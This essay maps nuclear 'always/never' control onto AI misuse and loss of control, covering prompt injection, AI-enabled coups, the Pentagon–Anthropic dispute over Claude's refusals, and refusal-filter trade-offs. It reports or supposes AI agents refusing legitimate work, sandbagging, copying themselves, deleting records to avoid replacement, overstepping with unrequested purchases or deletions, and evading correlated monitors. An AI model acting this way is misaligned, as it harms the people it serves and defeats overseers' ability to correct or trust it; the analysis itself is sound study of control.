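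An outsider can also misuse an AI agent without having an account. Agents read web pages, emails and files as they work, and the outsider can put an instruction in one of them, which the agent may follow as though it came from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarize her inbox, and one of the messages might contain an instruction to forward the others to a stranger.

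The user in this example has permission to use the agent, and her purpose is allowed. The person who wrote the message has no permission. This is still misuse, even though the user is the victim, because that person intended the harm. It is also a clear failure of negative control, because the agent forwarded the messages without a legitimate order.

An agent can obey a planted instruction because a language model takes in both the user's request and the contents of the inbox as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which words carry authority. When a missile crew receives an order, it opens a locked safe and compares the codes inside with those in the message, so a forger would need the codes as well as the right wording.

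Stricter identity checks on customers would not help, because the account is genuine and its owner is using it properly. OpenAI reports that Astra is "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its safety overview gives no failure rate. Limits on the agent are more useful, and OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to specify which systems and actions are authorized and to enforce this through the agent's permissions. For example, an agent that can read messages but not send them cannot forward an inbox, whoever wrote the instruction.

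Prompt injection can also make positive control fail. If the agent forwards the messages and still writes the summary, it has carried out both the legitimate order and the planted one. If the planted text makes it forward the messages instead of writing the summary, it has acted without a legitimate order and failed to act on one. The attack would then fall into both failing cells of the grid, whereas the simple mapping puts misuse in only one.

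### A legitimate authority with a harmful purpose

In all these cases, somebody above the wrongdoer has withheld permission, but the wrongdoer may also be the person who grants it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organization Forethought, argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. Its summary names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and warns that a coup could happen even in established democracies.

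Even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and those people can refuse. AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence could remove that dependence. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could make a coup easier. An AI workforce might be loyal only to an institution's leaders, someone might build a hidden loyalty into systems that others use, or a few officials might have exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. The argument concerns future systems and doesn't rest on any actual coup of this kind.

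Hidden loyalty is different from the other two. If an engineer secretly made a military AI system obey him and later used it against the government, negative control would fail because he would have no authority to give the order, as with a traitor in a missile crew. But if a head of state openly ordered a loyal AI workforce to arrest the opposition, both kinds of control would hold, even if the order was bad, because the system would do what the person in charge had ordered and nothing else.

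In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter writes that if AI systems took over a country on someone's instructions and then handed that person the power, alignment would appear to be working. The commenter also argues that such a coup could easily lead to a loss of control, because the plotters would have to trust the AI systems to seize power and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check. A misaligned system would then have a good opportunity to take power for itself.

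American nuclear weapons already depend on a single person in a similar way. According to a Congressional Research Service briefing, only the president can order their use, and he needs no agreement from military leaders or Congress, neither of whom can overrule him. The crews who carry out his orders need authorization for each act, but the system authorizes the president as a person. He identifies himself with a code, which confirms who he is but doesn't show whether his order is sensible.

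Knight-Boyle finds that the American system guards strongly against accidental and unauthorized use, but that preventing a president's illegal, mistaken or needless use depends on people's willingness to resist him. With land-based missiles, resistance is unlikely to stop a launch once the order has reached the crews. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two officers, and two crews turning their keys are enough to launch, even if the other six officers refuse. This helps positive control, because a few reluctant officers can't block a valid order, but it doesn't protect against a terrible order.

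An order to seize power is arguably illegitimate, whoever gives it. American service members must disobey illegal orders, so an AI system that carried out a coup might count as having acted without a legitimate order. This is a fair reading of "legitimate", but it only partly solves the problem. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to outright refusal. An order can also be lawful and still be disastrous. The United States has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first, and the laws of armed conflict are the only legal barrier to a president ordering it. Carrying out a lawful order of this kind would not violate negative control.

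The American debate is now largely about this problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* notes that past reforms were meant to prevent mistakes and launches by rogue commanders, while current proposals are meant to prevent an unwise first strike. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018) thought major changes would be needed to constrain a president who wanted to strike first without apparent cause.

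For now, the main check on the president is the need for other people's help. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that an unprompted order would lead officers to ask why the president wanted to use nuclear weapons at all. Feaver told the Senate that entirely removing people from the launch sequence had been possible for decades, but that every generation of strategic leaders had understood it would be extremely foolhardy. Davidson and colleagues fear that AI could likewise replace people in much of a government or an army.

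Davidson and colleagues propose remedies that limit authority instead of protecting it. They want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, check systems for secret loyalties and share the most advanced systems with several stakeholders. They also argue that governments should buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider. These remedies partly conflict with tiered access, which keeps dangerous capabilities within a small, trusted group. Tiered access makes misuse by ordinary customers less likely, but exclusive access is also one of the conditions that could make a coup easier. The number of independent bodies in the group therefore matters. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland among those with access to its cyber models, all for defensive work.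 That spreads the capability more widely than giving it to one government would, but OpenAI still decides who gets it.

### Which misuse negative control covers

How AI misuse fits the two terms depends on what authorization covers. In the table below, the middle column applies if authorization covers only the person, and the last column applies if it also covers the purpose.

| Misuse | Person only | Person and purpose |
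|---|---|---|
| **A thief uses a stolen account or model** | Negative control fails | Negative control fails |
| **A customer pursues a forbidden purpose** | Negative control holds | Negative control fails |
| **An outsider plants instructions** | Negative control fails, although the account is genuine | Negative control fails |
| **A legitimate authority pursues a harmful end** | Negative control holds | Negative control holds, unless a higher authority or the law has forbidden that end |

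The reading in the last column suits AI better, because otherwise GTG-1002 would count as a success for negative control as long as its accounts were valid. On that reading, negative control covers most familiar kinds of misuse. Treating misuse as a failure of positive control fits much less well, since an AI system that helps a thief or a spy may still work perfectly for everyone else.

Misuse and failure of negative control can each happen without the other. If a bomb goes off in a fire, negative control has failed, but nobody has misused the bomb. A ruler who turns an obedient AI system on his own people is misusing it without any failure of negative control.

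## AI that refuses, underperforms or is withdrawn as a failure of positive control

An AI system can also fail to carry out a legitimate order. This is a failure of positive control, the "always" half of the always/never dilemma. The system may break down, as a missile might, but its developer may also have trained it to refuse some requests or switched it off.

### Four ways an order can go unfulfilled

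Sometimes the system malfunctions. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warns that machine-learning systems work well on material that resembles their training data but can get much worse, without warning, on anything else. In its example, a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do badly on images of Russia or Germany, where the landscape is different. It might still give confident answers, so the people who ordered it to find enemy vehicles might not notice the failure as they would if a missile did not launch.

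A refusal is easier to notice than underperformance. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. The CDC had good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, but Anthropic had set up that version for the general public. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude also refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence, the conservative site PJ Media reports in *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Such requests can look like misuse because an analyst studying a terrorist plot may have to use much the same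 words as the plotters.

A system may also do a task badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines it as deliberately suppressing a demonstrated ability during an evaluation. An evaluator who sees only the answers has trouble telling a model that is holding back from one that can't do better. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that cues about the consequences of a test can make models underperform even if they weren't trained to deceive, although the computer code they wrote stayed correct. People can also instruct a model to hold back, so sandbagging doesn't prove that the model has goals of its own. Either way, sandbagging is more dangerous to a commander than a refusal, because he may act on bad work that he takes for the system's best instead of turning to another tool, as he could after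 a refusal.

Finally, the supplier may restrict or withdraw a working system. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted them on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Anthropic shut off access to both models when the controls arrived. The controls were prompted by a jailbreak that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had reported to the government, writes Masnick (2026) in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*. Customers with valid accounts and lawful purposes lost access to a working system. Positive control had failed for them, although the government had used its own authority to keep the models from people who might misuse them.

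### The dispute over Claude's use limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, from March 2025, and signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million that July. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

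In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable". He added that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over his department.

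Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. Amodei refused. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Ryan (2026) writes in *When the Guardrails Come Off* that within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to put models on classified military networks. OpenAI says that it also opposes mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but outsiders can't check how the agreement's terms work in practice because the deployment is classified.

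The Pentagon's stated fears were mostly about positive control. In a memo of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that the company wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Such an arrangement would have made an urgent order depend on reaching the company.

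Another complaint was that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports that Anthropic placed in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

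Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin found no basis for the fear that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Once a model runs on Pentagon systems, the company cannot see the prompts or access, alter or shut down the model. It can supply a replacement, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model before approving it. The two use limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. On 27 August, Lin struck down one designation as "illegal and baseless", ruling that the government had punished the company for criticizing it. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

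The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. By then, the government had abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority decided that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works simply by deliberately training it to refuse some tasks, however noble the company's intentions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" losing functions that it considered authorized and necessary, according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" further than Congress intended.

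The two rulings are legally compatible because the statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers "any person" and doesn't require a bad motive. Nuclear planners would recognize the majority's reasoning, since a supplier can make a weapon less dependable without being an enemy. But the reasoning is very broad. Every large developer trains its models to refuse something, and the government conceded, according to Lin's order, that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic makes a similar complaint in its rehearing request, arguing that the majority's reading presumptively covers every government contractor.

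Anthropic filed that request on 13 October 2026. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to reject it, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The request was still undecided in the latest reports before December. In the meantime, the ruling allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it on Pentagon work, but doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

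On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development, whereas RedState reports that the company had allowed it. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that the military kept using Claude in its bombing campaign against Iran after the designation. The Pentagon gave up a system that it was still using in a war because it couldn't be sure the system would always obey. Having other suppliers made this easier. By May 2026, as Harris and Cho note, it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems.

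### Whether military AI should be able to refuse

The case against refusal is partly about accountability, because voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in the Washington case, accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. He objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations".

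There is also an operational case against allowing a model to refuse. A commander who plans around a tool needs to know that it will work, and one refusal at a bad moment could get people killed even if the model's refusals were sensible on average. The CDC's experience suggests that some won't be sensible. An enemy might also learn what makes a model refuse and put that material where the model will encounter it. Paul Scharre similarly warns in *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) that enemies can weaken an AI system by planting false data in its surroundings.

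Anthropic's case for limits rests mainly on reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowing how the models fail, and that he was not second-guessing its expertise in running operations. If a model can't reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, letting it choose targets will sometimes cause an attack that nobody wanted. Refusing to let it choose targets reduces positive control but protects negative control.

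The soldier's duty to disobey illegal orders is a weaker argument for letting AI refuse, because the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses. A model with the same duty would also have to decide what is lawful, often from a few lines of text. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance, by contrast, concerns uses that may be lawful only because the law is out of date. That objection is serious, but it supports changing the law as much as letting a supplier decide.

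Some of the disagreement would disappear if both sides separated known limits from unexpected refusals. A commander can plan around a written limit, as he does around a missile's range, but not around a refusal he doesn't expect. Testing before deployment can turn some unexpected refusals into known limits, though it can't cover every situation, and a model that deliberately underperformed would make the results misleading.

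A written limit also lasts only as long as the contract does. Ryan thinks contracts are a poor place for the last safeguard because they "can change overnight". He wants legislators to create independent bodies, with security clearance, to check that the agreed limits work in classified systems. He also wants laws to protect civil liberties from what AI surveillance can now do. Thayer's complaint about a private veto would be much weaker if elected legislators set the limits.

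### When the system's own goals block an order

Developers or governments choose trained refusals and withdrawals, but an order can also fail because an AI system has goals that nobody intended. Scharre's essay for CNAS describes AI systems that secretly work against their users or developers as a new kind of insider threat. He lists behaviours that have already appeared in tests, including attempts by systems to copy themselves in secret and deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. Sandbagging is a failure of positive control because the system does not fulfil a legitimate order, whereas unauthorised copying is a failure of negative control because the system acts without one.

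The same unintended goal could produce both kinds of failure. For example, training might leave a system with the goal of staying in service. If its developer ordered it to help build a better replacement, it might do the work badly. If the developer prepared to shut it down, it might copy itself to another machine. The developer would face one problem, a system with the wrong goal, but the two acts would go into different failing cells of the always/never grid.

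Negative and positive control can both fail in a single episode. Scharre mentions a safety researcher at Meta whose AI agent began rapidly deleting her inbox and ignored her requests to stop. The deletion was a failure of negative control because she hadn't asked for it. Ignoring her requests was a failure of positive control because an order to stop is also an order. Nothing in Scharre's account shows that the agent had goals of its own, since an ordinary error could have had the same result.

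The plain definition of loss of control includes failures of both positive and negative control. If the responsible people can't direct or stop a system, their orders go unfulfilled, and if they can't constrain it, it may do things that nobody ordered. Both versions of the mapping are therefore wrong to place loss of control under only one of the two terms. Some failures of positive control also aren't losses of control. A model that refuses because its developer trained it to refuse is still under the developer's control, and a supplier that withdraws a model shows that it can still switch it off.

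### The cost of a stricter filter

Failures of negative control can lead people to give up positive control as well. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. CNAS reports that after the second incident, the US military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion. During that time, the army could not count on it to fire on enemy targets.

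Designers face the same choice when an enemy jams the radio link to an armed drone. A drone that needs a person's approval to attack is fail safe, but it becomes useless without the link. A drone that can attack alone remains usable, but nobody can call it back. ARI observes that autonomy is most valuable in the same conditions that make a mistake most dangerous. It proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for defensive systems that must react faster. The delay would reduce readiness somewhat but give a person a chance to prevent an unwanted attack.

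An invented example shows the trade-off in filtering requests to an AI agent. Suppose the agent receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them illegitimate. One filter stops 95% of the illegitimate requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the legitimate ones. A stricter one stops 99% of the illegitimate requests but wrongly refuses 5% of the legitimate ones. Suppose also that the agent oversteps its instructions in 1 of every 1,000 legitimate runs.

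| | First filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Illegitimate requests let through** | 5 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| **Legitimate requests refused** | 99 of 9,900 | 495 of 9,900 |
| **Legitimate requests carried out** | 9,801 | 9,405 |
| **Runs in which the agent oversteps** | About 9.8 | About 9.4 |

The stricter filter stops four more illegitimate requests but refuses 396 more legitimate ones, or 99 for each extra case of misuse it prevents. That might be justified if the misuse could help someone make a biological weapon, but hardly if it would produce a spam email. A better filter could both stop more misuse and refuse fewer legitimate requests.

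Overstepping falls slightly, from about 9.8 runs to 9.4, and only because the agent does less legitimate work. The filter judges each request before the agent starts, and the requests in these runs were legitimate. To halve the oversteps, it would have to refuse about half of all legitimate requests. Limiting what the agent can do during a run would address the problem more directly, but would sometimes block a step the task needed.

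## Whether an AI acting on its own goals is a failure of negative control

An AI agent may overstep during a legitimate run because of an ordinary error or because of a goal that nobody intended. It is unclear whether an act that comes from the agent's own goals is a failure of negative control. One can argue that it is, that it isn't, or that it is one only if the AI counts as something like a disloyal member of staff.

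### What the definition covers

Negative control fails whenever a system acts without a legitimate order, whatever its reason for acting. If an agent copies itself to another machine to stay in service, it does so without such an order, so the copying is a failure of negative control.

Negative control already covers accidental detonations, such as one caused by a short circuit, which don't need a user. It would therefore be odd to leave out an AI system that pursues an aim, even though one could object that the word "acts" settles the question in advance, since nobody uses an AI system that acts by itself.

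Safety engineers reach much the same conclusion without mentioning orders. In STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a controller, which may be a person or a machine, keeps a process within limits called safety constraints. If the process goes outside them, the controller has lost control, whatever the cause. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply the method to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* and stress that control can be lost even when every part works as designed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker, which produces a howl although neither device is broken.

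STPA, the hazard analysis that goes with STAMP, lists four ways a controller's action can be unsafe: the controller may fail to act when necessary, act when unnecessary, act at the wrong time, or act for the wrong length of time. The first two resemble "always" and "never", but they depend on whether the action is needed, not on whether it is authorized. A lawful president's needless launch order would be unsafe under STPA but counts as positive control holding in the four-outcome grid.

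The grid also leaves out timing, which Barrett and colleagues expect to be especially difficult because people and AI systems work at such different speeds. If a supervisor's order to stop comes ten seconds after an agent has emptied an account, the money will be gone even if the agent obeys at once.

In one of their scenarios, an AI system's goals differ from those its designers intended. It obeys orders, including an order to shut down, only when they don't interfere with its goals. Until an order conflicts with a goal, it behaves exactly like an obedient system. Negative control is an assurance about what a system would do, so this system's owners already lack it, even if the system has always obeyed.

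The definition therefore clearly counts an AI acting on its own goals as a failure of negative control, but it counts a burglar and a bolt of lightning the same way. STAMP doesn't distinguish them by name either, and Barrett and colleagues exclude malevolent people from their study. They also say that nobody yet knows whether the method would work for AI systems far more capable than today's.

### Locks around an inert object

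The argument against calling an AI's pursuit of its own goals a failure of negative control is that nuclear safeguards were designed for weapons, which have no goals of their own. An AI agent legitimately holds the passwords it needs for its work, so a coded lock wouldn't stop it.

The arithmetic of nuclear safety is also less reassuring here. Suppose a company runs two automatic checks on an agent's actions, and each misses one harmful act in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both checks will miss only one harmful act in a million. But if an act that gets past one check gets past the other half the time, the result is

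1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1/2,000

which is 500 times as many. Two checks that run on similar AI models could easily share blind spots in this way. An agent that was looking for a way through would do better still, because it would choose the acts that the checks tend to miss.

This argument counts strongly against copying nuclear safeguards but only weakly against using the nuclear term. Even before coded locks existed, an allied pilot who flew off with an American bomb without permission would have caused a failure of negative control. The term refers to the assurance against unauthorized use, even if people lack the tools to provide it.

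Some tools also limit the AI system itself. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the AI safety organization Apollo Research, distinguish a system's affordances (its resources and opportunities for affecting the world) from its permissions (what it may do with them). An agent might have access to a social media site but permission only to read posts, not to publish them. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the affordances and permissions its task requires. These limits work equally well against planted instructions, an agent's errors and its pursuit of its own goals.

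Storing a warhead apart from its missile limits the weapon in a similar way, but a warhead can't act to remove its limits. Stix and colleagues warn that a much more capable AI system might persuade people to give it further access, or get around its limits in a way nobody foresaw. They also expect commercial and strategic pressure to loosen the limits, since limits make an agent less useful.

### The AI as an insider

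Nuclear forces have safeguards against their own personnel, who may act on their own aims. Scharre suggests that an AI agent can also be an insider threat. If so, an unauthorized act by the agent is a failure of negative control for the same reason that an officer's launch without an order is.

Chin and colleagues give this view some support. They distinguish an entity, which sets goals, from a system, which an entity uses to achieve them. A thermostat is only a system, because someone else chooses the temperature. They would also count the more autonomous AI agents as entities, if the agents' behavior is goal-directed enough. One of their examples is a delivery driver who takes his truck across state lines and steals the cargo. The driver is in control throughout, but his company isn't. An AI agent that diverted the company's deliveries for its own goal would leave the company in the same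 position.

Barrett and colleagues also point out that people and AI systems are both grown, both depend on very large neural networks that are hard to inspect, and may both deceive. Institutions have long experience of controlling something more capable than the person in charge. For example, a chief executive manages thousands of employees who together know far more than she does.

But treating the AI as an insider changes what is under control. At a missile base, the weapon is the thing to be controlled, and the crew is one of the threats to it. An AI agent treated as an insider is like a member of the crew, and the thing to be controlled is whatever the agent can reach, such as a database, a bank account or a power station. "Negative control of the AI" then means negative control of the database, with the AI among the threats. This wording is clearer than the original phrase because it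 specifies what needs protecting. It works less well if the agent copies its own weights to an outside machine, because the agent is then both the insider and the thing stolen.

The measures that nuclear forces use on people are also weaker when applied to AI. Investigators can examine decades of an officer's life, but a new model has only its training and test results, and it may have behaved differently in the tests because it recognized them. The two-person rule depends on two people being unlikely to go wrong in the same way at the same time. If a company uses one copy of a model to check another, whatever leads a copy to do something forbidden may also lead the checker to approve it. Barrett and colleagues accept that AI may differ in kind from people in its speed, the scale on which it could deceive, and how hard it pushes towards a goal.

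In some ways, a company can check an AI agent more thoroughly than a human insider. It can record everything the agent does, which few employees would tolerate. It can also test the agent with the same temptation a thousand times in a mock office, changing one detail each time.

### One database, four causes

Suppose the staff of an online shop arrive on Monday to find that their customer database has gone. Nobody with authority ordered the deletion. It could have happened in at least four ways:

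| Source of the act | What happened | What would help to prevent a repeat | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outsider** | An attacker signed in with a stolen password | New passwords and security keys | Screening the staff |
| **Employee** | An administrator who was about to lose his job used his own login | A second person's approval for large deletions, and prompt removal of access | Stronger passwords |
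| **Software fault** | A clean-up script misread a date and selected every record | Correcting the script and testing it on a copy | Screening or passwords |
| **AI agent's own goal** | An agent with the goal of staying in service deleted records that would have led the shop to replace it | Restricting what the agent can delete, then finding and correcting the goal | Blocking only the command it used |

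All four cases belong in the same cell of the four-outcome grid, where the system acts without a legitimate order. In each case, the first step is to restore the database from a backup. The script would destroy the backup only by accident, but the attacker, the administrator and the agent might each have a reason to destroy it. The shop therefore needs a backup that none of their accounts can reach.

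The cases differ more in what happens afterwards. Correcting the script removes the fault, and the administrator can do no further damage from the inside once he has left and lost his access. Removing the agent's right to delete records would prevent a second deletion, but the agent would still have the goal that led to the first. It might overwrite the records with blanks or write misleading reports about its own performance. Every other copy of the model may have the same goal, including copies at companies with no connection to the shop.

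### The source of the act

The grid needs a second dimension for what brought the act about. Its two failures then appear as columns, and each source can lead to either of them:

| Source of the act | The system acts without a legitimate order | The system doesn't carry out a legitimate order |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsider** | A thief runs a stolen model | Planted text makes an agent abandon its user's task |
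| **Insider** | An employee deletes the database | A missile crew refuses to turn its keys |
| **Fault** | A script deletes the database | A model fails on images unlike those in its training |
| **The system's own goals** | An agent deletes the records that count against it | An agent deliberately does poor work on its replacement |

Misuse falls in the top two rows, and loss of control through an AI system's own goals falls in the bottom row. The rows therefore separate the two dangers much better than the columns do, although only the columns come from nuclear planning.

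Some cases don't fit neatly into the table's rows. An employee who carelessly deletes a database is an insider, but he hasn't misused anything, because he meant no harm. A fault can also become a loss of control if nobody can stop the system. Stix and colleagues name two possible triggers for a catastrophe, misalignment and what they call pure malfunction, and argue that malfunctions might still happen even if researchers had solved alignment. A ruler who turns an obedient AI system on his own people doesn't appear in the table, because the system carried out his order.

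Some acts have more than one source. When an outsider plants instructions in material that an agent reads, the outsider supplies the aim and the agent does the work. It seems best to classify such acts by whose aim they served, here the outsider's. If an act served no person's aim, its source is either a goal that the system acquired in training or a fault.

Engineers can try to distinguish a fault from a goal by blocking the route the system took. A faulty script will stop at the obstacle every time, while a system pursuing a goal will often look for another way. This test doesn't require knowledge of the system's internal workings. But it isn't conclusive, because an agent may also look for another way to complete the task its user set.

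The shop may not know which row applies. Its records might show only that a delete command came from a valid account at 2:14 on Sunday morning, which fits all four stories. An attacker might even have used the agent's account. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, list attribution among the problems that could make a loss of control hard to detect and contain during smaller wars, though they call that part of their argument speculative. Until investigators know the source, the sensible response is to suspend every account that could have given the command, including the agent's.

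Stix and colleagues mention a real case in which an AI coding system wiped a company's live database although its user had explicitly told it not to change anything. The system clearly acted without a legitimate order, but these facts don't show whether it had a goal that the deletion served or had just made a mistake.

### An authorized task done by unapproved means

Many cases are less clear-cut than an agent that deletes a database to protect itself. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that could use websites on a person's behalf, once made a purchase after its user had told it only to find the cheapest option. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before irreversible steps such as purchases, but Operator didn't ask.

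The user had ordered the search but not the purchase. If authorization applies only to the task as a whole, the agent was acting on a legitimate order and negative control held. If authorization must also cover the agent's actions, targets and means (its authorized scope), negative control failed when the agent paid. The second reading is better because, under the first, anything an agent did to complete a legitimate task would count as authorized.

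Scope has to mean more than what the software settings allow. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon deleted and rewrote the environment of one of the company's cloud services, causing an outage of over 13 hours. Chin and colleagues write that the system had "inadvertently" received the authority to do this. If authority just means that nothing prevented the act, the deletion was authorized and no control failed. But an open vault doesn't authorize a bank clerk to take the money. Likewise, the settings determined what the agent could do, and whether it was authorized to do it is a separate question. Narang makes the same distinction between a missile crew's ability to fire and its right to fire.

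Scope also can't consist only of written rules. An employer doesn't need to tell a new employee that he may not cut storage costs by deleting the customer database. Chin and colleagues observe that organizations never fully specify a task and rely on employees to fill the gaps with tacit knowledge, such as knowing not to embarrass the company. AI systems may lack this knowledge. Their scope therefore has to include some limits that nobody wrote down, and people will sometimes disagree about where those limits are.

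A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal deals with unwritten limits by referring to intent. Its definition of loss of control, which Stix and colleagues quote, includes an AI system that operates "beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". This would cover the purchase and the deleted database. But designers and operators may intend different things. A developer may want its agent to ask before every purchase, while a user may want it to buy things without asking. The bill also counts a system that behaves contrary to its instructions as a loss of control, so the definition would cover failures of both positive and negative control.

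It is also harder to distinguish a fault from a system's own goals when the system uses unapproved means. Suppose the shop tells an agent to reduce storage costs and the agent deletes the database. Costs fall, as the shop wanted, but nobody intended the agent to reduce them regardless of what the shop lost. Whether the agent had its own goal depends on how precisely one describes the goal, and there may be no correct level of precision.

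It is clearer how to prevent this failure than how to classify it. The agent should have to ask before doing anything that the shop can't undo. This protects negative control but weakens positive control somewhat, because an urgent job will wait if the person who must approve it is asleep. It also protects the shop only if that person reads the request. Chin and colleagues describe a Starbucks promotion in South Korea in May 2026, for which an AI tool had reportedly produced an offensive slogan. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed off without opening the attachments. The slogan was reportedly added later and never submitted for approval.

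### How much control, and whose

Even a clear failure of negative control may be too small to count as loss of control. Stix and colleagues sort events by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm and prevent the AI system from doing more. They arrive at three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
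- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as an event can be, with human extinction as the main example.

The Apollo researchers put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in economic damage. They took the figure from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost $1 billion or more, and adjusted it for inflation. They don't regard deviation as loss of control, and both the wiped database and the unrequested purchase are deviations in their scheme.

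They based the degrees on a review of 130 works, in which they found 40 scenarios of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost. Eight of those were bounded and four were strict, and none fell below the threshold. This is reasonable evidence of how researchers use the term, but not of how likely any of the scenarios is.

Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so their chart can't show an event that is mild but hard to stop, or severe but brief. An AI system's own goals could easily produce the first kind. The shop might lose only a few thousand dollars while thousands of copies of the same model kept running with the goal that caused the deletion. If a faulty script had caused the same loss, one correction would stop it. The source of an act is therefore a clue to how persistent the problem will be, which the size of the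 loss may not show.

A fixed threshold suits a national government, but the shop's owner may feel that she has lost control of something well before the damage reaches $1.4 billion. Chin and colleagues' definition covers her case because it treats control as relative to who holds it and at what level. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, whose outcome isn't already certain, and to achieve them reliably. After the deletion, the shop has lost control of its records, though the agent may have been in control throughout. If a backup lets the shop send out Monday's orders anyway, it has kept control of its higher-level goal of serving customers.

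The drawback of this flexibility is that the definition is very broad. On the paper's own account, people who miss trains and governments that lose elections have lost control of something. Most victims of misuse have too, since a burglar, for example, also prevents people from achieving their goals. The definition is useful for asking who lost control of what, but it can't distinguish AI that escapes control from AI that a criminal directs.

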